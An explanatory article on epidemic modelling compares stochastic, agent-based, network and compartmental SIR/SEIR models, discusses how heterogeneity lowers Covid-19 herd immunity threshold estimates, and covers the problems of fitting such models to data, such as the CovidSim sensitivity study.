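In the stochastic version of the SIR model, infectious periods are exponentially distributed, and there is a shortcut. The next thing an infected person does is either recover, with probability γ/(β + γ), or infect somebody, with probability β/(β + γ). In the second case there are two infected people, and both trees must die out:

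q = γ/(β + γ) + [β/(β + γ)] q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = γ/β, which is 1/R0. With R0 = 2.4, an outbreak from one case dies out 42% of the time. A modeller who averages the final size over all runs will report that about 51% of the population is infected, though almost no single run ends near that figure.

The 42% depends heavily on the exponential distribution of infectious periods, under which many people recover very quickly. *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (2018) shows that if everyone is infectious for exactly the same time, the chance of a major outbreak equals the final size. That chance is then 88%, so only 12% of outbreaks die out.

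Superspreading pushes the number the other way. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* describes the usual way to represent it. Each infected person has their own expected number of secondary cases, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R0 and dispersion k, and the actual number varies around that expectation by chance. The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution. The lower k is, the more people infect nobody while a few infect many. The equation for extinction becomes

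q = [1 + R0 (1 − q)/k]^(−k)

Setting k = 1 gives 1/R0 again, and a very large k gives the 12%. For Covid-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1, meaning that roughly a tenth of infected people caused 80% of transmission. With R0 = 2.4 and k = 0.1, putting a first guess of q = 0.9 into the right-hand side gives 0.885. Putting that back in gives 0.876, and repeating this brings q to 0.866, so about 87% of single introductions die out. Over that study's range for k, this share falls from 93% at k = 0.05 to 76% at k = 0.2.

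All these outbreaks have the same R0 and, if they take off, the same final size. They differ in their chance of dying out early, which matters mostly for the first few imported cases. With k = 0.1, the chance that ten separate imported cases all fail to start an epidemic is 0.866^10, or 24%. With fifty cases, it is less than one in a thousand. Once an epidemic has taken off, the deterministic equations are a good guide to its course under homogeneous mixing.

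The number of people infected can also become small later in an epidemic. Brill, Silvestrin and Gonçalves (2026), in *Epidemic Extinction in a Continuous SIRS Model with Vaccination*, studied equations in which recovered people lose their immunity and become susceptible again. Between waves the number infected could drop below one person, and the equations then produced a large second wave from that fraction of a person. In an agent-based version with 10,000 agents, the epidemic ended when the last case recovered. To correct the equations, Brill and colleagues treated a trough of 0.3 people, for example, as a 70% chance of extinction. This reproduced the broad pattern in the agent-based runs but somewhat underestimated extinction, because real chains of transmission can also end when several people are still infected.

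### Agents without a network

Relatively few published studies compare the two approaches. In *A Systematic Review of Spatial Epidemiological Modeling Approaches*, Oshinubi, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered 109 spatial models of Covid-19, of which 52 were agent-based and 32 were built on compartmental differential equations. They still called for quantitative research on which approach suits which problem.

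*The relationship between compartment models and their stochastic counterparts* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the large-population limit directly. Its simulated agents had no households or fixed contacts. Each day, every susceptible agent caught the virus with probability βI/N, and exposed and infected agents moved to the next stage with fixed probabilities. In a population of 1,010 with ten initial cases, the average of 1,000 runs differed from the accurate solution of the SEIR equations by a root mean squared error of 2.1% of the population.

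Most of this gap came from the one-day time step rather than from the use of agents. When Zhao and colleagues solved the same equations in one-day steps, the result was 1.5 points from the accurate solution, and the agent-based result was only 0.9 points from the one-day solution. In a second test, with a different model fitted to South Korea and 9,979 people, the agent-based result was within 0.1 points of the one-day solution but 1.2 points from the accurate one.

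Daily steps matter because growth compounds. In the town from the first section, infections initially grow at a rate of 0.28 a day. In continuous time, ten cases become about 2,700 after 20 days. A program that updates everyone once a day multiplies infections by 1.28 each time and reaches only about 1,400. Someone comparing the two curves could easily attribute the difference to the use of agents, when it actually comes from the daily steps.

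### Five networks

Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, used an agent-based model to simulate an SEIR-type disease with R0 = 4.125 among 200 people, starting with two exposed. They compared five contact networks with the same average contact rate. In the first, everyone could meet everyone. The other four, in which people had ten links on average, were a random network; a "scale-free" network, with a few very well connected hubs; a "small-world" network, with mostly local links and a few long ones; and a ring, on which people met only their five nearest neighbours on each side. Each network came in two versions, one where everybody had the same contact rate and one where rates differed. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, with the identical-rate version first in each pair.

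| | Infected by the end (%) | Peak share ill (%) | Day of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR equations | 98 | 27 | 48 |
| Everyone connected | 97 / 90 | 29 / 27 | 50 / 45 |
| Random | 92 / 86 | 27 / 25 | 53 / 50 |
| Scale-free | 92 / 80 | 25 / 24 | 61 / 44 |
| Small-world | 92 / 83 | 18 / 17 | 87 / 84 |
| Ring | 65 / 51 | 9 / 9 | 84 / 75 |

The two kinds of model give nearly the same answer when everyone is alike and connected to everyone else. A branching process with these parameters gives the chain of infection from each of the two initial cases a 14% chance of dying out, so both die out 2.0% of the time. In the simulations, 1.8% of outbreaks died out. Unequal contact rates make the final size smaller because the people with the most contacts catch the disease and recover early. The next section covers the effect on the herd immunity threshold.

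Rahmandad and Sterman were more impressed by the agreement than by the differences. The day of the peak in the equations fell inside the range covering 95% of the runs for all ten versions, and so did the height of the peak except in the small-world and ring networks. Final size did so in only three of the ten. This is a lenient test, since the more the runs scatter, the easier it is to pass, and in a city the scatter from chance would be much smaller than among 200 people. (They also tried 50 and 800 people and found little change, but 800 is still a village.)

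Their other yardstick, the uncertainty in R0, is more convincing. Estimates of R0 for smallpox run from 3 to 6, and varying it across that range in the equations puts the peak between day 36 and day 64 and its height between 22% and 32%. The peaks on the connected, random and scale-free networks stay within those limits, but those on the small-world and ring networks don't. The final size of the epidemic also falls below the equations' range of 94% to 99.7% in nearly every version of the agent-based model.

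They also tried a policy that cut contacts as cases accumulated, down to 15% of normal. In the equations, the policy reduced the final size of the epidemic from 98% of the population to 19%. In the scale-free network, it spared about three quarters of the population if people had equal contact rates, but less than 60% if they did not. If the policy is expensive, that difference could decide whether it is worth having.

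### Italy and Oahu

Real models differ from the SIR equations in several ways, and their results differ too. Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling*, compared two existing influenza models of Italy. One had 57 million agents with households, schools and workplaces. The other, GLEaM, was a metapopulation model that divided Italy into 39 areas around airports and each area's population into six age groups. Both models included chance, used the same latent and infectious periods, and received the same infected travellers from a simulated pandemic that began in Hanoi.

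The national peaks in the two models were usually two to four days apart, but the total numbers of infections were less close. At R0 = 1.5, 36% of Italians were infected in the regional model and 26% in the agent-based model, a difference of more than five million people. At R0 = 2.3 the figures were 56% and 49%. The gap was wider among people over 60, at 28% against 16% for the lower R0 and 49% against 35% for the higher. Many older Italians live in small households and no longer go to work, which only the agent-based model could reflect.

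The two models agree on timing partly because Ajelli and colleagues gave them the same R0, which they worked out from how fast the agent-based model's epidemic grew. This made both epidemics grow at much the same pace. Agent-based models are not always more detailed. GLEaM's epidemic came early in the south and on the islands, probably because GLEaM included air travel, which the agent-based model lacked.

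*The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* later found an error in the same direction, with more infections when the modeller averages over households. It cites the Italian study as evidence that the gap widens with R0, but in that study the gap for the whole population narrowed from ten points to seven as R0 rose. It widened only among the over-60s, from 12 points to 14.

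The Covid-19 comparison for the Hawaiian island of Oahu is weaker evidence of agreement than it first appears. In *A Study of Computational and Conceptual Complexities*, Kunwar, Markovichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted an elaborate SEIR model and the agent-based model Covasim to daily cases from March 2020 to April 2021. They concluded that both give very similar results on what matters for decisions. The fitted curves follow each other, including the spike in August 2020, but the team judged this from graphs, without a measure of error. The curves also ought to look alike because both models were fitted to the same data and the team calculated Covasim's transmission rates from the SEIR fit.

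In a second, more informative test, Kunwar and colleagues did no fitting. They gave both models a million people and 100 infections and ran them for a year, with and without vaccination. The curves again looked similar, though the researchers had to average 20 runs to draw each Covasim curve. Without vaccination, the individual runs had an average peak of 520 and peaked on day 341 on average, whereas the averaged curve peaked at 464 on day 321. Averaging runs that peak on different days lowers the peak, which makes the epidemic look milder than it is in a typical run, so a hospital planner should look at the individual runs.

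### Fixed partners and clusters

Most of the structural differences above arise because people meet the same partners repeatedly and those partners often know each other.

Suppose everyone in the town has n permanent partners, and an infected person infects each susceptible partner at a rate of τ per day. Setting τ = 0.48/n keeps the overall rate at the old β of 0.48. Under homogeneous mixing every contact is with somebody new, but here an infected person can infect each partner only once. The probability that this happens before recovery is τ/(τ + γ). A typical early case caught the infection from one of their partners, which leaves n − 1 to infect. They therefore infect an average of (n − 1)τ/(τ + γ) people, fewer than the 2.4 under homogeneous mixing.

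| Partners per person | R0 | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 39% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 80% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 86% |
| Homogeneous mixing | 2.4 | 88% |

With forty partners the SIR model is nearly right, and with four it is badly wrong. Yet it takes no simulation to produce this table. Joel Miller, Anja Slim and Erik Volz developed what they call edge-based compartmental models, which follow the links between people instead of the people themselves. Let θ be the probability that a given partner has not yet infected a randomly chosen person. A person with n partners is still susceptible with probability θ^n, and

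dθ/dt = −τθ + τθ^(n−1) + γ(1 − θ)

θ falls at a rate τ for every partner who is infected but has not yet passed the virus on. The share of such partners is θ minus the share still susceptible, θ^(n−1), and minus the share who recovered without transmitting, (γ/τ)(1 − θ). Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the final size. If people have different numbers of partners, averages over the distribution of partner numbers replace the powers of θ, but there is still only one equation to solve for the spread. Miller, Slim and Volz also derived versions for partnerships that change over time.

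Beck and Armbruster point to a 2012 proof that, as the population grows, a simulated epidemic on a random network converges to a deterministic limit of this kind, which Volz first described in 2008. Equations can therefore describe the large-population limit of an agent-based model with a network exactly, though they are not the SIR equations.

The edge-based equations assume that two partners of the same person are seldom partners of each other. That fails in families and school classes, where an infected child's classmates are busy infecting one another and later transmissions go to waste. Pair approximations can allow for this. They begin with ⟨SI⟩, the number of links between a susceptible and an infected person, because new infections occur at exactly τ⟨SI⟩ a day on any network. The SIR model replaces ⟨SI⟩ with nSI/N. A pair approximation gives it an equation of its own:

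d⟨SI⟩/dt = τ(⟨SSI⟩ − ⟨ISI⟩ − ⟨SI⟩) − γ⟨SI⟩

Here ⟨SSI⟩ counts chains of three in which the middle person is susceptible and has one susceptible and one infected partner. When the middle person catches the virus, a new S–I link appears. The other terms remove links, when another infected partner or the infected person in the link infects the susceptible one, or when the infected person recovers. The chains would need equations too, so the modeller estimates them from pairs, for instance

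⟨SSI⟩ ≈ [(n − 1)/n] × ⟨SS⟩⟨SI⟩/S

and the system closes with four variables. Matt Keeling's 1999 version adds a correction for the share of chains that close into triangles. What these methods cannot tell a modeller is which household or class an infection is in.

### Moving a transmission rate from one model to the other

Disputes about model type sometimes turn out to be about parameters. Rahmandad and Sterman describe one such dispute, over how to respond to a smallpox attack. In 2002, Kaplan, Craft and Wein used differential equations to argue for vaccinating the whole city. Halloran and colleagues simulated a community of 2,000 agents and preferred to vaccinate only the contacts of cases. They attributed the disagreement to the equations' assumption of perfect mixing. Kaplan and Wein then used Halloran's parameter values in their own equations and closely reproduced the agent-based results.

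Parameters can't be moved freely between models. Kunwar and colleagues note that SEIR models and Covasim both call their transmission parameter β, but the two are different quantities. The SIR model's β covers all of an infected person's contacts in a day, while Covasim's covers only one. Multiplying Covasim's β by the number of daily contacts only approximately converts it to the SIR value, because an infected person meets the same people repeatedly. If the chance of infecting a spouse is 5% a day, the SIR calculation gives 0.5 infections over ten days, but the chance of infecting the spouse in that time is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

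An R0 taken from one model can also give the wrong answer in another. The network with ten partners has an R0 of 1.74, but using that value in the SIR final-size equation gives 71% infected instead of the correct 80%. The formula for R0 can also differ between papers. Zhao and colleagues report an R0 of 5.2 for their SEIR model because they divide by the rate at which people become infectious. Dividing by the recovery rate, as is usual, gives 2.8.

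Rahmandad and Sterman measured how far a fitted R0 can be from the true value. They treated individual agent-based runs as real outbreaks and fitted the SEIR equations to them, 2,000 times. The fits were excellent, with a median R² above 0.98 for every network (1 is a perfect match). The true R0 was always 4.125, but the median fitted value was 4.21 when everyone was connected and alike, 3.10 on the random network and 1.61 on the ring. The equations cannot represent neighbours who share neighbours, so the fitting procedure lowers R0 until the epidemic is small enough. The final-size equation, rearranged as R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z, provides a check. On the ring, the share of people infected, z, averaged 0.65, which gives an R0 of 1.61.

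A modeller who treated the R0 of 1.61 as a property of the virus and gave it to agents on a ring would count the clustering twice and get far too small an epidemic. Using it to plan vaccination, with the usual formula 1 − 1/R0, would give a target of immunising 38% of people. The true R0 gives 76%, though neither figure is right for a ring. Zhao and colleagues needed smaller but not trivial changes just to compensate for daily time steps. They had to raise β from 0.96 to 1.09 and shorten the average infectious period from 2.9 days to 2.5.

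A safer method is to calibrate each model separately to something observable, such as the growth rate of cases. This ensures that the models agree only on the quantity being matched. In Ajelli and colleagues' two models of Italy, the epidemics grew at nearly the same rate, but at R0 = 1.5 the final share of people infected still differed by ten percentage points.

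## Do differences between people make SIR models wrong?

The SIR model overstates how many people must catch a disease before it declines, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to be infected. In fact, people with many contacts and people who are easily infected tend to catch it early, and once they are immune, each new case infects fewer others. In 2020, researchers who allowed for this estimated the herd immunity threshold for Covid-19 at between less than 10% and 43%, instead of the usual 60 to 70%. The lowest estimates turned out to be wrong, and all of them came from compartmental models, so they did not support some commentators' claim that SIR models were worthless.

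### Why the threshold falls

In a hypothetical town, the busier half of the population takes 85% of the risk of infection and the more careful half takes 15%. A busy person is 5.7 times as likely as a careful one to catch the virus and has 5.7 times as many contacts to pass it on to, so the busy half accounts for 97% of the spread at the start. If R0 is 4, the SIR formula puts the herd immunity threshold at 75% of the population. In this town, each case infects fewer than one other person once 77% of the busy half and 23% of the careful half have had the virus, which is only 50% of everybody.

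Real people come in more than two types. *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2020) gives each person a susceptibility x, with an average of 1. The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of x divided by its mean, measures how much people differ and is 0 if everyone is identical. At any moment, a person with x = 2 is twice as likely to catch the disease as a person with x = 1. The share of people with susceptibility x who have not yet caught it is exp(−kx), where k grows as the epidemic goes on. By the time half of the people with average susceptibility have caught the disease, 75% of those with twice the average have caught it, but only 29% of those with half the average.

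The algebra becomes simple if x follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can have a long tail of high values. When a share S of the population is still susceptible, the average susceptibility of those people has fallen to S^(CV²). One case then infects

R0 × S × S^(CV²)

others, where the SIR model has only R0 × S. Setting this to one gives the threshold

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1+CV²))

If people differ in exposure, meaning how many contacts they have, S^(CV²) comes in twice. The people still susceptible have fewer contacts through which to catch the virus, and when they do catch it, they have fewer contacts to infect. The threshold is then

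1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1+2CV²))

With R0 = 2.5, CV = 1 and 80% of people still susceptible, a case infects 2.0 others in the SIR model, 1.6 if susceptibility varies and 1.3 if exposure varies. The table gives the thresholds and the epidemic's final size if nobody takes any measures, which follows from the same equations.

| R0 = 2.5 | CV = 0 | CV = 1 | CV = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, people differ in susceptibility | 60% | 37% | 17% |
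| Threshold, people differ in exposure | 60% | 26% | 10% |
| Final size, people differ in susceptibility | 89% | 60% | 29% |
| Final size, people differ in exposure | 89% | 48% | 19% |

These thresholds apply only to immunity gained through infection. Random vaccination does not reach the most socially active people first, as infection tends to, so planners of such a campaign still need the old formula, which gives a threshold of 60%.

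None of this requires agents. The model is an SEIR model in which each compartment is divided by x, just as other modellers divide theirs by age. When susceptibility varies, Montalbán and colleagues show that the whole thing collapses exactly into an ordinary SEIR model with one change. With S and I as shares of the population, the first equation becomes

dS/dt = −β I S^(1+CV²)

so a modeller can represent a whole population of different people by changing one exponent. Nor was the idea new. Ellison (2020), in *Implications of Heterogeneous SIR Models for Analyses of COVID-19*, traces compartmental models with unequal contact rates back to the late 1980s. Glenn Ellison, an economist at MIT, was writing mainly for other economists, who were building on the plain SIR model that spring and had mostly not adopted the extension.

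### How different are people?

The answer depends almost entirely on CV, and the two best known estimates of 2020 used very different values.

In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) used a compartmental model with six age groups and three levels of social activity. Half of each age group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. They simulated an epidemic under restrictions, lifted the restrictions once it was over, and looked for the smallest first epidemic that would prevent a second. With R0 = 2.5, the herd immunity threshold fell from 60% to 43%. Age alone lowered it only to 56%, and activity alone to 46%. At the threshold, 78% of the most active teenagers had been infected but only 15% of the least active people over 60. Britton and colleagues had picked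 the three activity levels arbitrarily, and they asked readers to treat the 43% as an illustration rather than a best estimate.

The activity levels in their model have a coefficient of variation of 0.48. Putting that into the gamma formula for exposure gives a herd immunity threshold of 46%, the same figure they got from differences in activity alone. The two groups of researchers therefore agree on the mathematics.

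Gabriela Gomes's group arrived at far lower thresholds because it estimated far larger differences between people. In July 2020, Aguas, Corder and colleagues fitted the gamma models to daily cases in four European countries (*Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics*). For exposure, they estimated a CV of 1.6 in England, 2.7 in Spain, 2.9 in Belgium and 4.0 in Portugal. The thresholds were about 20% for England, 11% for Spain and Belgium, and 6% for Portugal. Contact surveys suggest much smaller differences, and Aguas and colleagues calculated a CV of only 0.3 to 0.5 from the POLYMOD diaries. They rightly argued that averaging people into age groups hides most of the variation, and instead inferred the total variation from the shape of the epidemic curve.

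That is risky, because an epidemic that slows in April might be slowing either because many of the people with the most contacts have already been infected or because people are staying at home. In a later paper, *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, the same group (Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) fitted deaths in England and Scotland up to 1 July 2020 under two assumptions about transmission. When they assumed that it stayed at its lockdown level until July, they estimated a herd immunity threshold of 34% (95% interval 25% to 57%). When they assumed that it returned gradually to normal over the 120 days after lockdown, they estimated 15% (12% to 17%). The second version fitted the deaths better and looked more precise, but the estimate rose to between 25% and 29% when they extended the data to February 2021.

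Ellison had also warned that early cases come mostly from the most active groups and provide little information about everyone else, even though the epidemic's final size can depend on how active those other people are. He thought this probably made forecasts from homogeneous models overconfident.

Differences between people can also distort estimates of R0. In April 2020, Marginal Revolution's *Epidemiology and selection problems and further heterogeneities* printed an email from Richard Lowery about the projections for Austin, Texas. The modellers there seemed to estimate R0 from how fast cases doubled at the start. If the first people infected also infect the most others, early growth exaggerates how fast the disease will spread later.

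Johnson (2024), in *Epidemic modelling requires knowledge of the social network*, shows how large this error can be, using an agent-based SIR model with 10,000 agents who have five contacts each on average. On a random network with a 48% chance of transmission per contact, about 88% of agents caught the disease. Johnson then used a scale-free network, in which a few agents have more than a hundred contacts, and a 12% chance of transmission. The early curve looked nearly the same, and a scientist who assumed random mixing would have estimated R0 at 2.4 in both cases, but only 20% of agents on the scale-free network caught the disease. Johnson chose an extreme network, and he concedes that nobody has detailed data on the contacts through which respiratory viruses spread, so an agent-based modeller has to guess the network just as a compartmental modeller has to guess CV.

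### Five charges against SIR

The July estimates set off an argument among bloggers and their readers that mixed up two complaints, one about treating people as identical and the other about using equations. It began with a blog post that dismissed the 60 to 70% threshold as nonsense. The blogger found the paper by Aguas and colleagues hard to follow and unconvincing, but thought its estimates plausible. According to the post, the usual figure came from a naive SIR model that makes five mistakes. It assumes that people are equally susceptible, equally infectious and equally exposed, and that they meet at random, and it ignores changes in behaviour. The post claimed that all five were large errors in the same direction.

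The post was right that differences in susceptibility and exposure lower the threshold, but it exaggerated by how much. Its main example was the town described above, where half the people take 85% of the risk and R0 is 4. It put the threshold there at around 35%, but the correct figure is 50%. Even if only the busy half caught the virus, 39% of the town would have to be infected to reach the threshold.

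Differences in how readily people infect others do not lower the herd immunity threshold on their own. As one commenter under the post pointed out, if people's infectiousness is unrelated to their chance of catching the virus, those infected late are on average just as infectious as those infected early. Differences in infectiousness matter when the people more likely to catch the virus are also more likely to spread it. This correlation is probably common, since a person with many contacts has more chances to do both. *Heterogeneity and Superspreading Effect on Herd Immunity* (Oz, Rubinstein and Safra, 2020) includes it in its calculation.

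Non-random contacts can change the result in either direction. On Rahmandad and Sterman's ring, where people meet only their neighbours, the epidemic ended much smaller than in the equations. But people who escape infection on a ring tend to live next to one another. If one of them later caught the disease, hardly anyone nearby would be immune, and another outbreak could start even though most of the population is immune. *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks* (2023) emphasises that immunity works differently on a network than in a model where everyone can meet everyone. A commenter made much the same point about cities, noting that immunity in Milan does not protect Naples, so a single threshold for Italy means little.

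The criticism about behaviour is based on a misunderstanding of the herd immunity threshold. The threshold is the level of immunity at which people could go back to normal without setting off an outbreak, so by definition it leaves out precautions. A modeller can include precautions by lowering the transmission rate, β. That option doesn't mean the models of 2020 handled behaviour well.

Another commenter objected that the most influential model, Imperial's, was an agent-based model, not an SIR model. The commenter thought it gave everyone the same susceptibility, but said that this would be easy to change in an agent-based model and that there was little evidence of large differences in susceptibility apart from those due to age.

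That is correct, and it refutes the blogger's claim that the most influential models were naive SIR models, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they treated people as too much alike. Imperial's simulation infected 81% of people, not far below the plain SIR model's 88%, whereas a coefficient of variation of 1 for exposure would bring the figure below 50%. Imperial's agents had different homes, schools and jobs, but these differences evidently did not make some agents persistently much more exposed than others. Britton and colleagues noted that complex models often divide people by age and place but leave out differences in social activity within each group, which mattered more than age in their own model.

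A third participant argued that the Imperial model was worse than SIR because it had accumulated detail for a decade, whereas a useful model has a few parameters that people can measure. In the commenter's view, agent-based models were good for finding out which parameters matter, but not for simulating a country. The commenter had a point about herd immunity, since CovidSim's 940 parameters changed the share infected by seven percentage points, and a single well-chosen one could have changed it by forty. But that parameter, CV, doesn't meet the commenter's requirement that people can measure it. In *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) describe variable susceptibility as almost impossible to measure, and show that it has the same effect in a model as assuming that part of the population is immune from the start.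 The commenter also overlooks that Imperial's detail did help in comparing measures such as household quarantine.

### What became of the low estimates

Aguas and colleagues forecast that Belgium, England, Portugal and Spain would reach herd immunity between July and October 2020, and that the epidemic would be mostly over by the end of the year. Gomes told Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian news agency, that there was no need to sacrifice many lives to reach herd immunity, or to keep people at home for months until a vaccine came. Agência FAPESP also reported that experts at a webinar in August interpreted data from the Brazilian state of Amazonas as support for a herd immunity threshold of about 20%.

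The forecast failed. England and Scotland had a major wave in the autumn and winter, and Amazonas had a deadly second wave in January 2021.

A second wave does not by itself prove that the threshold is high, because restrictions may have stopped the first wave well before it reached even a low threshold. Britton and colleagues had shown this in simulations with a threshold of 43%, where the strictest measures kept infections so low that a large second wave followed when the measures ended.

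Antibody surveys are better evidence, because they show how many people the virus reached. Participants in the online argument pointed out that more than 60% of people in some neighbourhoods of Indian cities had already been infected. An epidemic can overshoot its threshold, but not by that much. With R0 = 2.5 and a CV of 2 for exposure, the threshold is 10% and an unchecked epidemic ends at 19%, or at 31% if R0 is doubled. However, people in a crowded neighbourhood may differ less in their contacts than people across a whole European country, which would make the neighbourhood's CV lower and its threshold higher. The surveys therefore rule out 10% as a general rule, but they don't establish the threshold for England.

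The waves could also come back because people's social activity changes from month to month. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues modelled this in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2021). Someone who goes to several parties in one week is more likely to catch the virus that week. Since people typically pass Covid-19 on about five days after catching it, that person is probably still going to parties when they become infectious. A fast first wave therefore infects many of the people who are most active at the time, and the epidemic slows sharply. A few months later, other people are going to parties, and many of them have never had the virus, so infections could rise again.

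To measure the effect, Tkachenko and colleagues replaced the SIR model's R0 × S with R0 × S^λ, where λ (lambda) is 1 if everyone is alike. In Gomes's model of exposure, λ is 1 + 2CV². Tkachenko's team found a λ of between 4 and 5 using data on hospital patients and deaths from the first wave in New York and Chicago, and separate estimates for US states. Studies of face-to-face contacts suggested a long-term value of about 2. For R0 = 2.5, a λ of 4 gives a herd immunity threshold of 20%, close to what Aguas and colleagues found for England, and a λ of 2 gives 37%. An analyst who fitted only the first wave would get the 20% threshold and mistake a pause in the epidemic for herd immunity.

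The model projected that New York would have no second wave before September 2020 even if the city dropped every precaution in June. None came that summer, but New Yorkers were still wearing masks and keeping their distance, so this was a weak test, as Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledged. Second waves reached both cities in late autumn. The team's estimates of λ from the first wave may also be too high, because people were becoming more careful during that wave. Correcting for how much people travelled lowered the New York estimate only from 4.5 to 4.1, but travel data do not record who wears a mask. The team's follow-up, *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics leads to waves* (2021), used the same kind of changing social activity to explain repeated waves and plateaus.

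New variants then raised the herd immunity threshold. *Emulation of epidemics via Bluetooth-based virtual safe virus spread* cites an R0 of 5.1 for the Delta variant, which gives a threshold of about 80% by the simple formula. With the CV of 1.12 for exposure that Gomes and colleagues estimated in 2022, the threshold rises from about 25% for the original virus to 37% for Delta.

Fading immunity was a bigger problem, because it can make a herd immunity threshold meaningless. Montalbán and colleagues found that if infection leaves people with more than 1/R0 of their original risk of catching the disease, it never dies out and everyone eventually catches it repeatedly. That limit is 40% for the original virus, with an R0 of 2.5, and about 20% for Delta. If a past infection cut the risk by 70%, the remaining 30% would be below the limit for the original virus but above it for Delta.

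Gomes and colleagues defended their approach in the 2022 paper, but with higher thresholds of 25 to 27% for England and 26 to 29% for Scotland. They stressed that these applied to the virus of early 2020. They estimated that neither country would have reached its threshold by June 2021, so without vaccines the researchers too would have expected another wave when restrictions ended. They projected that this wave would be about a tenth the size of the one in a homogeneous model. Their models also fitted the deaths far better than the homogeneous model did, and their estimated CVs agreed with contact surveys.

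The better fit is evidence that spread slowed faster than the SIR model allows, but it does not show why, because people growing more cautious as deaths rise would slow an epidemic in much the same way. The agreement with contact surveys is a better argument, though it does not show that the same people keep having many contacts from one season to the next. Gomes and colleagues' CV for exposure corresponds to a λ of 3.5, whereas Tkachenko and colleagues put the long-term value at about 2. With an R0 of 2.8, these values give herd immunity thresholds of 25% and 40%, compared with 64% in the plain SIR model.

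## How are the models fitted to data, and what does detail cost?

Modellers rarely know the parameters of a new disease, so they calibrate their models to recorded cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Often many sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. Statisticians call parameters identifiable if only one set of values fits the data well. Early in an epidemic, parameters usually aren't identifiable, even in a model with only three. Adding detail makes the problem worse unless researchers measure the extra parameters separately.

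### One curve, two epidemics

At the start of an SEIR epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, and cases grow exponentially at a rate r per day. Putting that growth into the equations for exposed and infected people gives

R0 = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period)

where the latent period is the average time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. If cases double every three days, r is 0.231. If both periods last three days, R0 is then about 2.9. If both last five days, it is about 4.6. The early case curve is the same in both epidemics, so it cannot show which R0 is right.

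The difference matters for policy. A lockdown that cut transmission by 70% would reduce the first epidemic to 0.86 new infections per case, so it would shrink. The second would still have 1.4 new infections per case and would double about every 19 days.

Data from after the lockdown began would settle the matter only if the modeller knew how much the lockdown cut transmission, which is usually something they are trying to estimate. Suppose cases halve every two weeks once it begins. The model with three-day periods fits if the lockdown cut transmission by 75%, and the model with five-day periods fits if it cut transmission by 88%. R0 is as uncertain as before, because the new data are needed to estimate the lockdown's effect.

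Jahedi and Yorke (2020), in *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, found larger differences between versions of a compartmental model with ten groups of people, each with its own contact rate. They varied the days on which people were infectious and the groups' contact rates within limits they considered reasonable, while keeping the epidemic's initial growth at threefold a week. The share of people who escaped infection was 15 times as high in one version as in another.

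### Measuring the inputs separately

The solution is to measure a parameter directly instead of fitting it. Researchers can estimate the latent and infectious periods by following infected people and those they infect. Contacts are harder to measure. Gilbert, Chattoe-Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Why We Need More Data before the Next Pandemic*, reviewed the available data and found that almost all models of the UK epidemic relied on either the POLYMOD diaries or a project called BBC Pandemic.

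In the contact matrices that modellers make from POLYMOD, eight hours in a bedroom with a partner and a three-word exchange with a bus driver each count as one contact. An evening in a crowded, badly ventilated pub counts as none if the person doesn't talk to or touch anyone. The matrices also don't show whether today's contacts are the same people as yesterday's, which an agent-based modeller needs to know. The original diaries do record how long each contact lasted and how often the two people usually meet, so modellers can recover some of this information from them.

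BBC Pandemic used a phone app to record the movements and contacts of 28,947 people for a day. It recorded locations only to the nearest kilometre, which is too coarse to tell a pub from a park. A companion study in the town of Haslemere logged which of 469 volunteers were near each other, every five minutes for three days. To protect the volunteers' privacy, the researchers released the data without ages or any other personal details. Time-use diaries, in which people write down what they do all day, increasingly include where they were and who was with them. But few people keep one for more than a few days, so the diaries don't show how behaviour differs between term time and holidays.

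Compartmental models need less of this, though Gilbert and colleagues point out that splitting the compartments leaves fewer people in each and adds more rates to estimate. Agent-based models avoid some of that problem because they apply the same rules across the whole population. Ideally, though, their builders would know when each person in a sample entered and left each disease state, and whom that person met in between.

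### Which of CovidSim's 940 inputs mattered?

Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, led a study of how unmeasured inputs affected the results of CovidSim, the program behind Report 9. CWI (2021) describes the main obstacle as the "curse of dimensionality". Trying every combination of just three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. The team instead used a method that starts with very few values and adds runs only for the inputs that turn out to change the result.

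The figure of 940 counts every entry in the program's input files, including many, such as those for vaccination, that had no role in the Covid-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial group, the team picked 60 inputs to examine and used exploratory runs to narrow these to 19. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range, based on data or expert judgement, and treated every value in it as equally likely. The team then ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios from Report 9. Both combined case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone and school closure. The stricter scenario had an R0 of 2.4 and introduced distancing and school closure at 60 intensive care cases a week. The looser one had an R0 of 2.6 and introduced them at 400 a week.

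Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. Edeling's runs averaged almost twice that figure, and a few reached five or six times that figure. In the looser scenario, a single run with Report 9's settings took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, while runs with other plausible settings took less than 200.

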